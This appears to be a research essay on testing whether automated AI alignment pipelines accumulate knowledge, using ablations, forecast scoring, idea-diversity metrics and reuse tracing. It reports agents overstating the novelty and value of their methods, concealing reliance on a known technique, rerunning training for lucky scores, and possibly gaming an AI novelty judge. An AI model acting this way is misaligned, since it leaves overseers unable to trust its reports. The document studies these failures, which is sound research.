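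Chen and colleagues go too far in concluding that the objective matters and the data does not. No run combined the added term with public data only, so nobody knows how much the self-made data contributes once the objective is good. The comparison also covers only one failure and one model, with a single run per version and no held-out tests. The fall from 26.4% to 4.5% is probably too large to be chance, but the 7.7-point gap between the top two runs could be chance, given how much repeated searches differ.

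People designed this comparison, so it provides little evidence about whether the agents understood their own method. Agents can run ablations themselves, though. Wen and colleagues report that their April agents usually tested the parts of a method while trying to raise its score, and dropped most of those that didn't help. That improves the method, but it doesn't test the agent's explanation of why the method works.

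An observer could test such a reason on the winning method for deception. The agent attributed the method's success to pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a planted statement was true. The observer could drop the true half of each pair, retrain the model and count how often it "corrects" true statements. If the agent's explanation is right, that number should rise sharply. If it doesn't change, the method works for some other reason. Removing each of the method's six types of training example in turn, with three random seeds each, would take 18 half-hour training runs and cost less than $30.

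### Reasons that the agents wrote down before the result

An ablation can test an explanation only if there is a clear record of it. The frozen write-ups from the August experiment provide that record. In one example that Chen and colleagues print, the agent proposes training a model to prefer answers that keep to its original position after the user objects. The agent expects this to work on unseen questions because the training rewards consistency on any topic. A reader can compare this expectation with the result.

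Freezing the reasons prevents them from being changed later, but it doesn't make them true. The agents wrote a plausible motivation for every method, including those that failed. An observer can test whether these motivations help predict results by showing a reader pairs of write-ups with the scores removed, one from a method that scored well and one from a method that scored badly. If the reader can't tell which method scored better, the motivations don't help predict results.

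The August rules prohibited write-ups from claiming any outcome, to keep the abstract neutral. The abstract would stay neutral if an agent recorded a numerical forecast in a separate field hidden from the other agents.

### How to score a forecast

To test whether findings help people predict, the observer plans some new experiments and asks readers for the probability that each will succeed, before and after they read the pipeline's findings. A language model can make both sets of forecasts in separate sessions, so that the first set doesn't influence the second. The Brier score measures how far the probabilities were from what happened:

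Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

N is the number of forecasts, p is the stated probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In this invented example, a method succeeds if it closes at least 20% of the headroom on a held-out benchmark.

| Experiment | Forecast before | Forecast after | Success | Squared error before | Squared error after |
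|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 80% | Yes | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 50% | 70% | Yes | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 70% | 90% | Yes | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 40% | 30% | Yes | 0.36 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 60% | 20% | No | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| 6 | 50% | 30% | No | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 7 | 30% | 10% | No | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 8 | 70% | 40% | No | 0.49 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 40% | 20% | No | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 50% | 60% | No | 0.25 | 0.36 |
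| Brier score | | | | 0.246 | 0.133 |

Before reading the findings, the forecaster did hardly better than someone who always says 50%. Reading them improved eight forecasts and worsened two. Learning how often methods succeed overall can produce some of an improvement like this, but it explains almost none of this one, since a constant forecast of 40% would score 0.24. The improvement of 0.113 has a standard error of about 0.05, so ten forecasts are barely enough, and forty would halve that error.

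Another group should read findings of the same length from unrelated work, because unrelated notes helped agents about as much as relevant ones in Qin et al. Some of the experiments should also involve a failure the pipeline has never worked on. Otherwise, knowing one benchmark's quirks may be enough to do well on the test.

### Forecasts of real machine learning experiments

Models can forecast some experiments well without reading any findings, so the forecasts made before reading them are essential. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had models propose and carry out changes to solutions for eight machine learning competitions. Five models then predicted the new score for each of 269 changes. The best forecaster, Claude Opus 5.5, got the direction right 82% of the time, and its predictions shared 49% of their variance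 with the real changes. It underestimated large effects, and its accuracy varied widely between competitions. Half the proposals were meant to lower the score, which may have made the direction easier to guess than in a pipeline where every change is meant to help.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) come closest to the before-and-after test in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*. They collected records of 2,653 experiments on training and running language models and had Claude Opus 5 predict the results of other experiments with and without these records. They scored how well it ranked the experiments, where 1 means the correct order and 0 means no relation to it. Records from the same set-up raised the average score from 0.51 to 0.77 across five set-ups. In a separate comparison, records from four other set-ups raised it from 0.63 to 0.73.

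The second result matters more for accumulation because experience from one set-up improved forecasts in another. Records from other set-ups also increased the best gain by 11.6% when the model chose 24 experiments over eight rounds.

A simple program that looked up the most similar past experiments did much worse in new set-ups, at 0.36. In one case, it predicted that a variant of the training algorithm Muon would help because similar changes had mostly helped elsewhere. But the new set-up already used Muon, and the variant made the model worse. Claude predicted this result almost exactly, even without the records. A list of past successes can mislead a reader who doesn't know what each one depended on.

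Wang and colleagues compared 13 models on one set-up, and the weakest forecaster with records beat the strongest without them. In the research tasks of Li and colleagues, by contrast, the choice of model mattered more than lessons from an earlier task. Hundreds of results from closely related experiments may be more useful than a few written lessons. The set-ups in the transfer test had much in common, since all of them trained small language models from scratch. Although the records are useful to a model that can read hundreds of them, they are raw results and not stated findings.

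Good forecasts don't require an explanation. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could predict which of two published ideas had done better on a set of benchmarks. GPT-4.1 did no better than chance. After training on 6,000 older pairs and with a tool for searching earlier papers, it was right 77% of the time. On 45 pairs about language models, it got 64% right, while a majority vote of five specialists got 49%. That difference is only seven pairs, so the lead over the specialists is uncertain.

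When the researchers trained the model to write out its reasoning first, accuracy fell to 48%, so only the version that gave no reasons could predict. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) found that even small models with such training can match or beat leading general models. A pipeline could train such a forecaster on its own logs and save a great deal of computing. It would then have accumulated a skill, but others could not state or check what the forecaster had learned.

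### Virtual worlds with known rules

In real research, an observer often can't tell whether an explanation is correct. Rowstron and Chadha (2026) avoided this problem in *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* by inventing the laws themselves. At ARIA, a British research funding agency, they built five virtual worlds, each with about five rules that contradict ordinary science. Albert, a system of cooperating agents, could run experiments with simulated instruments for up to 24 hours and then had to submit a theory.

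With GPT-5.5, Albert found all five rules of the chemistry world. With Gemini 3.5 Flash, it found two of those five and all the rules of the cause-and-effect world. It found at most three rules in each of the ecology, physics and genetics worlds with either model. So agents can discover some rules that they could not have memorized, though the reported scores are the best of three runs in each world.

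The scoring counted correct rules and ignored false ones, so an agent could add ten wrong guesses to three right answers without lowering its score. Requiring each submitted theory to also predict the results of twenty new experiments in its world would fix this, because any false rule could make its predictions less accurate.

Rowstron and Chadha also tested memory on another task, in which Albert mixed 40 ingredients to make the best material. Some versions could pass general strategies, but no specific answers, from one run to the next. Neither passing on strategies nor being able to write code improved the results reliably.

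An alignment team could build a similar test by planting a fault with a known cause. For instance, it could train a small model to give in to users only when they mention a professional qualification, then ask the agents to find out when the model gives in. The test would show whether a pipeline had repaired the fault without discovering the rule.

### Two research questions without a score

Albert's worlds have a correct answer, but many research questions have none that a program can check. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect a change in the kind of data given to a model for tables. The agents had six days and $3,000 in model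 calls for each question, and researchers who had written the original papers graded the results as conference reviewers would.

The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments and repairs to crashing processors. The reviewers liked the literature surveys, recognized some of their own early ideas and found a few minor results interesting. But they clearly rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures in the logs:

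- **Poor judgment of what counts as enough evidence.** The agents drew broad conclusions from small, artificial or hand-picked datasets.
- **Uncreative responses to problems.** Automated reviewers raised many of the objections that the experts later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims.
- **Failure to leave a dead end.** In the study on tables, the agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and then argued that nothing of the kind could work. It kept to this conclusion, although 110 hours remained.
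- **Poor use of resources.** Both agents left more than half of their budget for model calls unspent.
- **Drifting away from instructions.** The agents ignored rules about exploration time, and both papers exceeded the page limit.

Notes on such a dead end could keep later agents from trying an idea that might have worked, as with the algorithm that DeepSeek gave up after one try.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers had already answered the same questions in their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. The agents had to deliver a paper, which may have pushed them toward writing up a negative result. Repeating the study on tables with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software produced most of the same failures, although that agent used up its budget in just over two days. Newer models may do better. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some core team members are known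 for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near.

Twelve collaborators had made forecasts beforehand, and the median forecast gave the agents a 30% chance of at least a weak acceptance. Even these specialists misjudged which part of the work would be hard. Nine of eleven expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix, and that did not happen.

An alignment team can do the same with its own unpublished results. For example, before Anthropic published the sycophancy ablation, it could have asked a new team of agents whether the data or the objective mattered more. People who knew the result could then have graded the answer.

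### Does alignment need understanding?

A developer might reasonably reply that the goal is a safe model and that an explanation is optional. In the April report, Wen and colleagues defend judging research by its outcomes. They respond to the criticism that models lack research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, by arguing that a sufficiently varied set of attempts may be enough if only the final result counts. An elegant idea, such as calculating the probability that each label is correct, can perform worse than simple self-training.

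Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, support part of this case. They define taste by results, so a researcher who reaches the same score with half the compute has twice the taste. Claude Opus 5.5 refused one of their benchmark's eight tasks. On the other seven, the best human experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much compute as the model did (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). But they chose tasks with quick feedback and easily verified results, where outcomes are the best guide.

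Relying on outcomes has a precedent in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it works. They could do this because they had seen its effects in patients similar to the ones they were treating.

Alignment often lacks that reassurance. If a model passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For 548 conversations, the number in the August audits of larger models, that is 0.55%, or about 5,500 failures in a million conversations. This limit applies only to conversations like the tested ones. A developer who claims that a model will also behave well with more power, or in a kind of work nobody has simulated, needs an explanation of why the tests still apply.

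Prediction matters more as tests become more expensive. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only when agents work for days, so measuring them will take many long runs. They suggest training models to forecast which repairs will work and saving the long runs for the most promising ones. But a model trained on short experiments may forecast poorly for long ones.

Wen and colleagues also worry about results that nobody can follow. They could still understand their agents' ideas, and checking those ideas took far less time than inventing them would have. But they expect that rewarding agents only for outcomes will eventually produce ideas that are hard to verify, and then "science is no longer about understanding but merely hill-climbing." They propose training agents to make their work legible. The sycophancy and deception write-ups show that legibility is not enough, since a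 clear account of a method can still give the wrong reason for its success.

How much explanation a finding needs depends on what a developer wants to claim. Good measurements are enough to show that a repair reduces sycophancy on a given model and a known set of tests. To claim that the repair will work on the next model or in untested situations, the developer also needs to explain why it works and when it should fail. For instance, if a developer knows that a defense against prompt injection only teaches a model to ignore commands inside documents, they can look for a second defense before an attacker gives the model commands directly.

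## Measure how new, how varied and how complex the ideas are

A pipeline's logs hold every idea the agents proposed, including those that failed. These ideas might show accumulation, since agents that keep learning should eventually propose methods they could not have thought of at the start. Studies of research agents usually measure how varied, novel or complex the ideas are. Each measure can change for reasons unrelated to learning, so it needs a check before it counts as evidence.

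### Variety as entropy

To measure variety, the observer sorts the methods into families, which are groups that share one core technique. Shannon entropy then expresses how evenly the methods are spread over the families:

H = −Σ pᵢ × log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of methods in family i, and the result is in bits. Suppose that four of the last eight methods against sycophancy use self-distillation and two use preference optimization, which trains a model to favor the better of two answers. One more edits the model's internal activity, and one merges two models. Then

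H = ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 3 + ⅛ × 3 = 1.75 bits

The entropy would be 0 if all eight used self-distillation and 3 bits if each belonged to a different family. Raising 2 to the power of H gives the number of equally popular families that would produce the same entropy, which is about 3.4 here.

The result depends heavily on how finely the methods are divided into families. In the August run on sycophancy, 98% of the methods used self-distillation. If the remaining 2% count as one family, the entropy is 0.14 bits. But 74% of the methods in that run also edited the model's internal activity. Splitting self-distillation into methods with and without this editing would raise the entropy to about 0.95 bits, although the methods are the same. An observer should therefore fix the families before the run and compare only entropies calculated with the same families and the same number of methods.

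### Why variety helped in April and not in August

In April, Wen and colleagues compared two teams of nine agents, one with assigned directions and one without. Claude sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families, and the researchers calculated the entropy of these families across the agents at each point in the run. The team without directions soon concentrated on a few techniques, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. The team with directions kept its ideas varied, improved faster and reached a higher PGR.

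The comparison had only one team of each kind, so luck may explain part of the lead. The directions were also hints, so a team that starts with a list of promising areas may do better because one of them is good, even if variety itself contributes nothing.

In August, Chen and colleagues sorted the methods for each failure into seven to ten families and measured entropy over a moving window of 41 methods. The average entropy stayed near half its maximum and drifted down slightly, while the scores kept rising. A typical run reached about 80% of its final score in its first quarter. Most teams settled on one technique partway through. The teams on privacy, hallucination and reward hacking kept exploring to the end, and their best methods closed 57%, 40% and 96% of the headroom. They had no clear advantage over the other teams, but this comparison is weak evidence because the ten failures involve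 different models and tests.

An experiment on jailbreaks is more informative because the failure and the model stayed the same. Chen and colleagues ran three kinds of team, seven times each. One kind received no human idea, one received a single idea shared by all five agents, and one received a different idea for each agent. The different ideas produced more variety at first, with an entropy of 1.9 bits compared with 1.5 for a shared idea. This advantage disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the run all the teams were near 0.4 bits, roughly the entropy when ten of the last eleven methods belong to one family. The teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead, but the difference was within the margin of error.

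This does not contradict the April result, because the August teams lost their extra variety almost at once, so the experiment did not test the effect of lasting variety. An observer could test it by requiring some teams to make one attempt in five outside the leading family and comparing their final scores with those of unrestricted teams.

The variety lasted in the April experiment but not in the August one, probably because people knew less about the April problem. Published methods had reached a PGR of only 0.23 in April, so the agents had good reason to look elsewhere. For the August failures, the literature offered well-known fixes, and the agents mostly adopted them. On power seeking, for example, 95% of the methods used preference optimization. The small budget also ruled out other options. Only 2 of the 1,601 methods relied on reinforcement learning, which is hard to fit into 30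 minutes on one processor.

The August agents also read a leaderboard before every attempt and could extend the leading code, which draws a team toward the leading approach. Repeated refinement can also make ideas more alike, even without a score. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), a study of product ideas, an agent that refined its ideas twice scored 0.575 for diversity, where 0 means identical ideas. When a person chose the problem and the AI supplied the solution, diversity was 0.739. The assigned directions in April may have kept ideas varied in a similar way.

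But convergence can result from learning. On jailbreaks and concealing uncertainty, the August agents started with supervised fine-tuning and switched to preference optimization around the midpoint, once it performed better. A random search stays equally varied throughout because its results don't affect what it tries next. High entropy is therefore not a sign of accumulation, though it may still help a search. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) cites a finding by Audran-Reiss and colleagues that agents with more diverse ideas do better on MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions.

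An observer can separate learning from habit by giving one team of agents a leaderboard with shuffled scores. If this team settles on the same technique as a team with real scores, the results did not cause the convergence. This is quite likely on sycophancy, where the agents favored self-distillation throughout. The first 20 proposals on a new problem matter most for measuring accumulation. If persistent teams try the family of techniques that eventually wins sooner than reset teams do, they have learned from earlier problems which techniques to try.

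### Few of the ideas are new

Most of what agents propose is a variation on something already published. Li and colleagues had AI judges examine each model's best solution to each of 36 tasks, and only 3 of the 252 solutions counted as novel. The rest mainly adapted or combined known techniques. That may have been sensible, because the tasks rewarded performance and a known technique is often the quickest way to get it. To call 3 in 252 a low rate, we would also need the rate for human solutions to the same tasks.

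Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, made a much larger comparison with human work. They collected 219,655 ideas from five agent frameworks and five language models, in 155 research areas from microscopy to offshore wind power. Each attempt started from five related papers. All but the simplest framework could search for more, but only among papers available at the time. In every framework, the models were instructed to produce novel ideas.

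The researchers converted each idea and each human paper into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Texts with similar content have embeddings that are close together. Three of the four measures are based on these embeddings, and the fourth compares keywords.

| Measure | Agents' ideas | Human papers |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance between two ideas in the same area | 0.554 | 0.599 |
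| Distance from the five starting papers | 0.322 | 0.410 |
| Share of the field's leading keywords in the following year that the ideas covered | 28.5% | 36.5% |
| Citations of the 20 most similar human papers | Fewer | More |

The agents' ideas were more alike than those in human papers, stayed closer to their starting point, anticipated less of the next year's research and resembled less-cited work. More elaborate frameworks had little effect on how alike the ideas were. The average distance between ideas was 0.546 for a single prompt and 0.541 to 0.570 for the four agent frameworks. A stronger model did not make the ideas more varied either, since GPT-5.4 produced the most concentrated ideas of the five models.

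Some of the gap probably comes from the design. The human papers in the second comparison only had to cite one of the five starting papers, so they could cover quite different subjects, while the agents had to work from all five. Their authors also wrote later and knew of developments that the agents could not look up. Texts by one language model tend to sound alike, which may reduce the distance between their embeddings even if the ideas differ. The agents ran no experiments, so the study covers only their initial ideas and doesn't show where a long search would take them.

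An observer can apply this method to an alignment pipeline by measuring how far the proposals on each new problem are from the literature survey and from the pipeline's own earlier write-ups. If proposals move away from the survey and toward the pipeline's earlier findings, the agents may be building on their own work. Distance alone doesn't prove this, because a nonsensical proposal is also far from the literature.

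### Ratings and a filter for novelty

Chen and colleagues had three Claude models rate ideas from 1 to 100 on two scales. Dissimilarity measures how far a method is from anything published, and surprise measures whether a researcher who knew the literature would have thought of it. A surprise rating from 21 to 40 means an obvious combination of standard techniques, and one from 41 to 60 means a less obvious adaptation. The 30 human proposals averaged 42 for surprise, compared with 33 for a random sample of agent methods and 36 for the agents' winning methods. If the judges were biased toward ideas from another Claude model, the true gap would be larger.

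They then tested whether more novelty would improve the results. In new runs on sycophancy and power seeking, an agent could train a model only if Claude Sonnet 5 rated its proposal above 60 for surprise. Agents could revise and resubmit a rejected proposal any number of times.

| | Sycophancy, no filter | Sycophancy, filter | Power seeking, no filter | Power seeking, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
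| Surprise rating of the winner | 39 | 64 | 42 | 66 |
| Headroom closed | 23% | 34% | 41% | 41% |
| Petri audit | Safer than the untrained model | Barely safer than the untrained model | Safer than the untrained model | Much safer than without the filter |

With the filter, agents found a better method for power seeking, though the benchmarks did not show that it was better. For sycophancy they found a worse method that scored higher on the benchmarks. There was only one filtered run per failure, so all of this could be chance. The higher ratings were also nearly guaranteed, because the filter rejected anything rated below 60 and the model that ran it was one of the three later judges. Agents could resubmit as often as they liked, so they may just have learned to describe their methods in a way that this judge rated as surprising.

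### How far to trust an AI judge

*Old Ideas, Novel Problems* (Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues, 2026) shows how easily such ratings change. The researchers collected ideas from papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, whose reviewers had agreed on whether the work was original. Six language models judged the ideas. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an accuracy score of 80.5 out of 100, while GPT-5.4 scored 66.6. When the researchers deleted a warning against giving credit for trivial changes, Claude fell to 73.9 and GPT-5.4 rose to 76.6. In comparisons between two ideas, telling a judge that reviewers had found one novel and the other not could reverse more than half of its verdicts on the same pairs. Letting the judges reason longer or read related papers helped little.

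AI judges may also favor the kind of idea that models write. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) found that AI judges preferred research questions written by models, while experts preferred the questions from real papers, which were broader and less obvious. The judges came much closer to the experts when asked how narrow a question was. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), the correlation between any model's ratings and scientists' ratings was at most 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

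Some evidence is more favorable to AI judges. *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* (2026) reports that an AI judge's novelty scores differed from experts' scores by 1.70 points, and that the experts disagreed with one another about as much (1.73). The comparison somewhat favors the judge, because its score was measured against a combined expert score, which is less noisy than one person's opinion.

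An observer who uses AI judges should keep the prompt and the models fixed throughout the study and include some reference ideas whose novelty is already known. If the average rating of new proposals rises while the ratings of the reference ideas stay the same, at least the rating standard has not changed.

### A test of invention that needs no judge

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI that uses measurement instead of opinion. Epoch AI gave agents a problem that had been solved by a recent human invention they had never seen. The invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training technique in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of processor time and no internet access to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Each agent's score was the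 share of SDPO's gain that it achieved.

GPT-5.6 Sol's method appeared to achieve 35% of the gain, but it made training much slower. At similar training times, the method accounted for 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying techniques Sol already knew. Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Both agents also reran nearly identical training in the hope of a lucky result, and both write-ups overstated how new and useful the methods were.

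The SDPO paper was probably in the newer models' training data. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without mentioning SDPO, but fell short of the original. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Fable 5 also failed to match the original when Epoch AI gave it the text of the paper. The low scores therefore reflect difficulty in making ideas work as well as in coming up with them.

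The comparison is harsh because SDPO is a published success, and the test leaves out the many human projects that failed in the same period. The test also covers only one invention. Still, other tests support the same conclusion. The AI company Prime Intellect ran a hill-climbing contest without internet access for models including Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and no run produced a fundamentally new method. Kirgis and colleagues saw similar difficulties in open-ended research.

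The test would be a good way to check for accumulation if an observer ran it with both persistent and reset teams. Both would try to match several alignment methods too recent for the research model to know. If persistent teams recovered a growing share of the human gain and reset teams did not, earlier work would have made the agents more inventive, regardless of how a judge rated their ideas.

### Complexity

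Complexity is a concern because an agent can keep raising its score by adding tricks that each suit a particular test. In April, Wen and colleagues measured complexity by lines of code, lines in a summary of the method, and a rating by Claude. Complexity and PGR rose together at first, then PGR kept rising while complexity stayed nearly level. In August, Claude Sonnet 5 rated the complexity of each write-up from 1 to 100, with at most 15 for a single standard training step and over 80 for six or more interacting parts. Complexity rose on all ten failures.

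The difference may come from how the agents worked. The April agents usually dropped parts that did not help. The August agents could keep extending existing code, so a useless part could stay as long as it did no harm. The August score also covered several benchmarks and a capability check, so a method may need an extra component to protect one of them. 63% of the methods included a component to preserve the model's general abilities.

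Complexity does not seem to have caused the higher August scores. Later methods were more complex and scored higher, but among methods from the same stage of a run, the link between complexity and score was weaker or even reversed. Larger training sets did not generally help either. In seven of the ten failures, the amount of data was almost uncorrelated with the score.

Complex methods can still be worthwhile. One April method trained 16 copies of the student, refined each through small random changes to its weights, and combined their answers. It reached a PGR of 0.93, compared with 0.68 for the simple two-step method. An observer should therefore count only the parts whose removal worsens results on a held-out benchmark. If seven of a winning method's ten parts make no difference, the agents have accumulated tricks. They may have learned what is essential if later problems take fewer necessary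 parts and results stay as good.

### Trace what later methods reuse

Knowledge accumulates only if later methods depend on earlier findings. Measures of novelty, variety and complexity don't capture this dependence, but an observer can look for it directly.

Suppose a pipeline has finished its work on deception and stored a training script and a card with the principle that pairs of examples which differ in only one respect teach a model to attend to that difference. The pipeline then works on four other failures, and the observer examines one successful method from each.

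| Later method | Same code as before | Agent opened the card | Uses matched pairs | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, against sycophancy | Yes | No | No | Copied code |
| B, against prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes | The agent may have applied the principle |
| C, against jailbreaks | No | Yes, and cites it | No | A mention without any use |
| D, against hallucination | No | No | Yes | The agent already knew the technique |

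Method B contains no code from the work on deception. It uses matched pairs in which the same command comes once from the user and once from a document the model is supposed to summarize, and the model learns to obey only the user. This looks like a principle applied to a new problem, but it could also be a coincidence, as in method D. In the August experiment, 55% of all methods used matched pairs, although the teams could not see one another's work.

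To measure the card's effect, the observer restores the agent to the moment before it proposed method B and has it make 40 proposals with the card and 40 without. Suppose 80% of the proposals made with the card use matched pairs, compared with 50% of those made without it. The card then raises the rate by 30 percentage points, with a standard error of about 10. This test requires no training, only model calls.

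The observer also has to check that the principle was useful. If method B closes 45% of the headroom with matched pairs and 30% with the same documents unpaired, the pairing adds 15 points on the new problem. For method A, the observer has to measure how many attempts or hours the copied script saved, because an agent without it would probably write another one and end with a similar score. Both kinds of reuse are valuable, but the script helps only where the same procedure applies, while the principle can lead to methods that the original authors never considered.

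Several existing tools can collect the necessary records. *BrainPilot* (2026), a system for brain research, has agents report each step and the earlier steps it builds on, in a record that nobody can edit afterwards. *When Does Execution Provenance Help Agent Memory Retrieval?* (2026) links two steps automatically when the later one uses exactly the same file, address or identifier. This matching finds copied material, like the script in method A, but misses a principle that an agent has reworded.

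*Intern-Atlas* (2026) offers a better model for principles. It maps links between published AI methods and records whether a paper extends an earlier method, solves the same problem differently or only mentions it. Each causal link comes with quotations about the earlier method's weakness, the new mechanism and its disadvantages. A language model draws these links, so people should check a sample. *AgentTrails* (2026), which reconstructs such links from agents' logs, notes that no benchmark exists for checking their accuracy.

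The observer should rely on a record of everything the agents open, which is more dependable than what they choose to cite. GPT-6 Astra did not mention SDPO in its write-up, but the log showed it searching the code for that name. The record is particularly important if the pipeline copies all findings into each agent's workspace. Wen and colleagues found that this copying worked better than a searchable database, because agents came across results they would not have known to look for.

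With these records, the observer can take the ten best methods on each failure and count how many depend on a finding from an earlier failure. This count should rise if the pipeline accumulates knowledge, whereas if it only optimizes, nearly all links stay within one failure. Accumulation should also mean that more of the links lead to findings that build on earlier findings. If every link leads back to the same card about matched pairs, the pipeline has accumulated only one useful finding.

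## Use the verdict in forecasts of automated alignment work

A forecast of how much alignment work AI agents can finish before a more capable model arrives should depend on whether the agents accumulate knowledge. A pipeline that builds on earlier results can have the same scores today as one that only repeats a search, yet the two can differ widely after twenty projects.

### Two models of many projects

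Suppose first that every attempt is an independent draw from the same pool of methods. If the true quality of these methods follows a normal distribution with standard deviation τ, the best of n attempts is above the average method by roughly

lead of the best ≈ τ × √(2 ln n)

This is the earlier formula for lucky scores, applied to real differences in quality, and it again gives a somewhat high estimate. The exact average is 3.24τ for 1,000 attempts and 3.43τ for 2,000, so doubling the attempts adds about 0.2 standard deviations. If τ is 10 points of headroom, the second thousand attempts add about 2 points. Gaining a full standard deviation over the first thousand would take about 50,000 attempts in total. Each new problem needs a new search, so ten problems take ten times as many attempts as one.

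Now suppose that each project cuts the cost of the next by a fixed share s. If the first project costs one unit, then

total cost of n projects = (1 − (1 − s)ⁿ) / s

If each project takes 10% fewer resources than the one before, ten projects take 6.5 units instead of 10, and the tenth takes 0.39. Every repair needs some training and testing, so the total must keep growing as projects are added, but the formula caps it at 10 units. If every project needs at least 40% of the resources the first one took, ten projects take 7.9 units.

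The saving may also stop growing. In one comparison by Qin and colleagues, the benefit of experience leveled off after four earlier tasks. The last column of this table is based on the assumption that the same happens with whole projects.

| Projects | No accumulation | 10% saving each time | 10% saving that stops growing after four projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.5 | 7.4 |
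| 20 | 20 | 8.8 | 13.9 |

The two kinds of accumulation are hard to tell apart after ten projects, but after twenty, one costs over 50% more than the other. A forecaster who has seen a saving on the first few problems therefore shouldn't assume it will hold over dozens.

### How well anyone knows the parameters

An observer can estimate τ from a complete log by taking the variance of all scores and subtracting the variance between repeated scorings of the same method. The estimate applies only to the problem and search method that produced the log.

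Measuring the saving s requires comparing persistent and reset runs on a series of problems, and nobody has published such a comparison for alignment. The experiment with six alignment failures described earlier would measure s only roughly. If the number of attempts needed to reach a given standard varies by about 40% between identical runs, then with six runs per arm at each position in the series, a measured saving of 10% would have a 95% range of about 4% to 15%. Ten projects would then take between 5.4 and 8.4 units.

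Today's uncertainty is larger. Experience saved Qin and colleagues' agents time at the start but made little difference to most final results, so the saving depends on the standard a project has to reach. For long searches on alignment failures, a cautious forecaster might consider savings from about 20% down to slightly below zero, since some lessons misled agents.

Both models also hold the research model fixed. Published forecasts are mostly about what happens when it improves.

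### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) simulates how AI could automate the research that produces better AI. In the first stage, AI takes over all the coding at a leading company. In the second, AI matches the best human researcher in research taste, which here means skill at setting directions, selecting experiments and learning from them. In the third, AI systems that no longer need human researchers improve their successors.

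In the third stage, new ideas become harder to find, so each further gain takes more research effort, but better taste gets more value out of each experiment. If taste improves fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty, each doubling of capability takes less time than the one before, even without extra computing power.

The forecasting model assumes accumulation, since every gain in capability is available to the next round and its definition of taste includes learning from experiments. But coding and taste are its only research skills, so it doesn't separately represent what a pipeline keeps in its notes and code. A comparison of persistent and reset runs could be used to add this, because it shows how much more value the same AI model gets per experiment when it has earlier findings. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that only some of its parameter values are based on data and the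 rest are intuitive guesses.

Such guesses can change a forecast a great deal. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) examines one parameter of the model, which controls whether each doubling in the length of coding tasks AI systems can handle is easier than the last. Changing it could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. METR's own model omits this parameter but doesn't treat research taste as a separate skill, so it can't represent a pipeline that codes well while learning little.

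The forecasters have since found a measure that depends less on such guesses. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo's median estimates were that uplift is 2 in August 2026, that its excess over 1 doubles every five months, and that it reaches 20 at full automation. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, and puts full automation in May 2028. The three estimates would be the same even if the agents forgot everything after each project.

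### Returns to research at Forethought

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* asks whether better software alone could make AI progress faster and faster while the hardware stays the same. It concludes that this is plausible. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the process into three steps:

1. A more capable AI supplies more research labor.
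2. More labor adds to total research effort, unless a shortage of computing for experiments holds it back.
3. More effort produces a more capable AI.

Progress accelerates only if the whole loop is strong enough. Accumulation matters most in the third step, because researchers who can build on earlier results make more progress with the same effort than those who have to repeat old searches. Davidson infers the strength of this step from overall progress, which also depends on how hard the remaining ideas are to find. A low return could therefore mean that the agents forget what they learn, or that they remember it but have run out of easy ideas.

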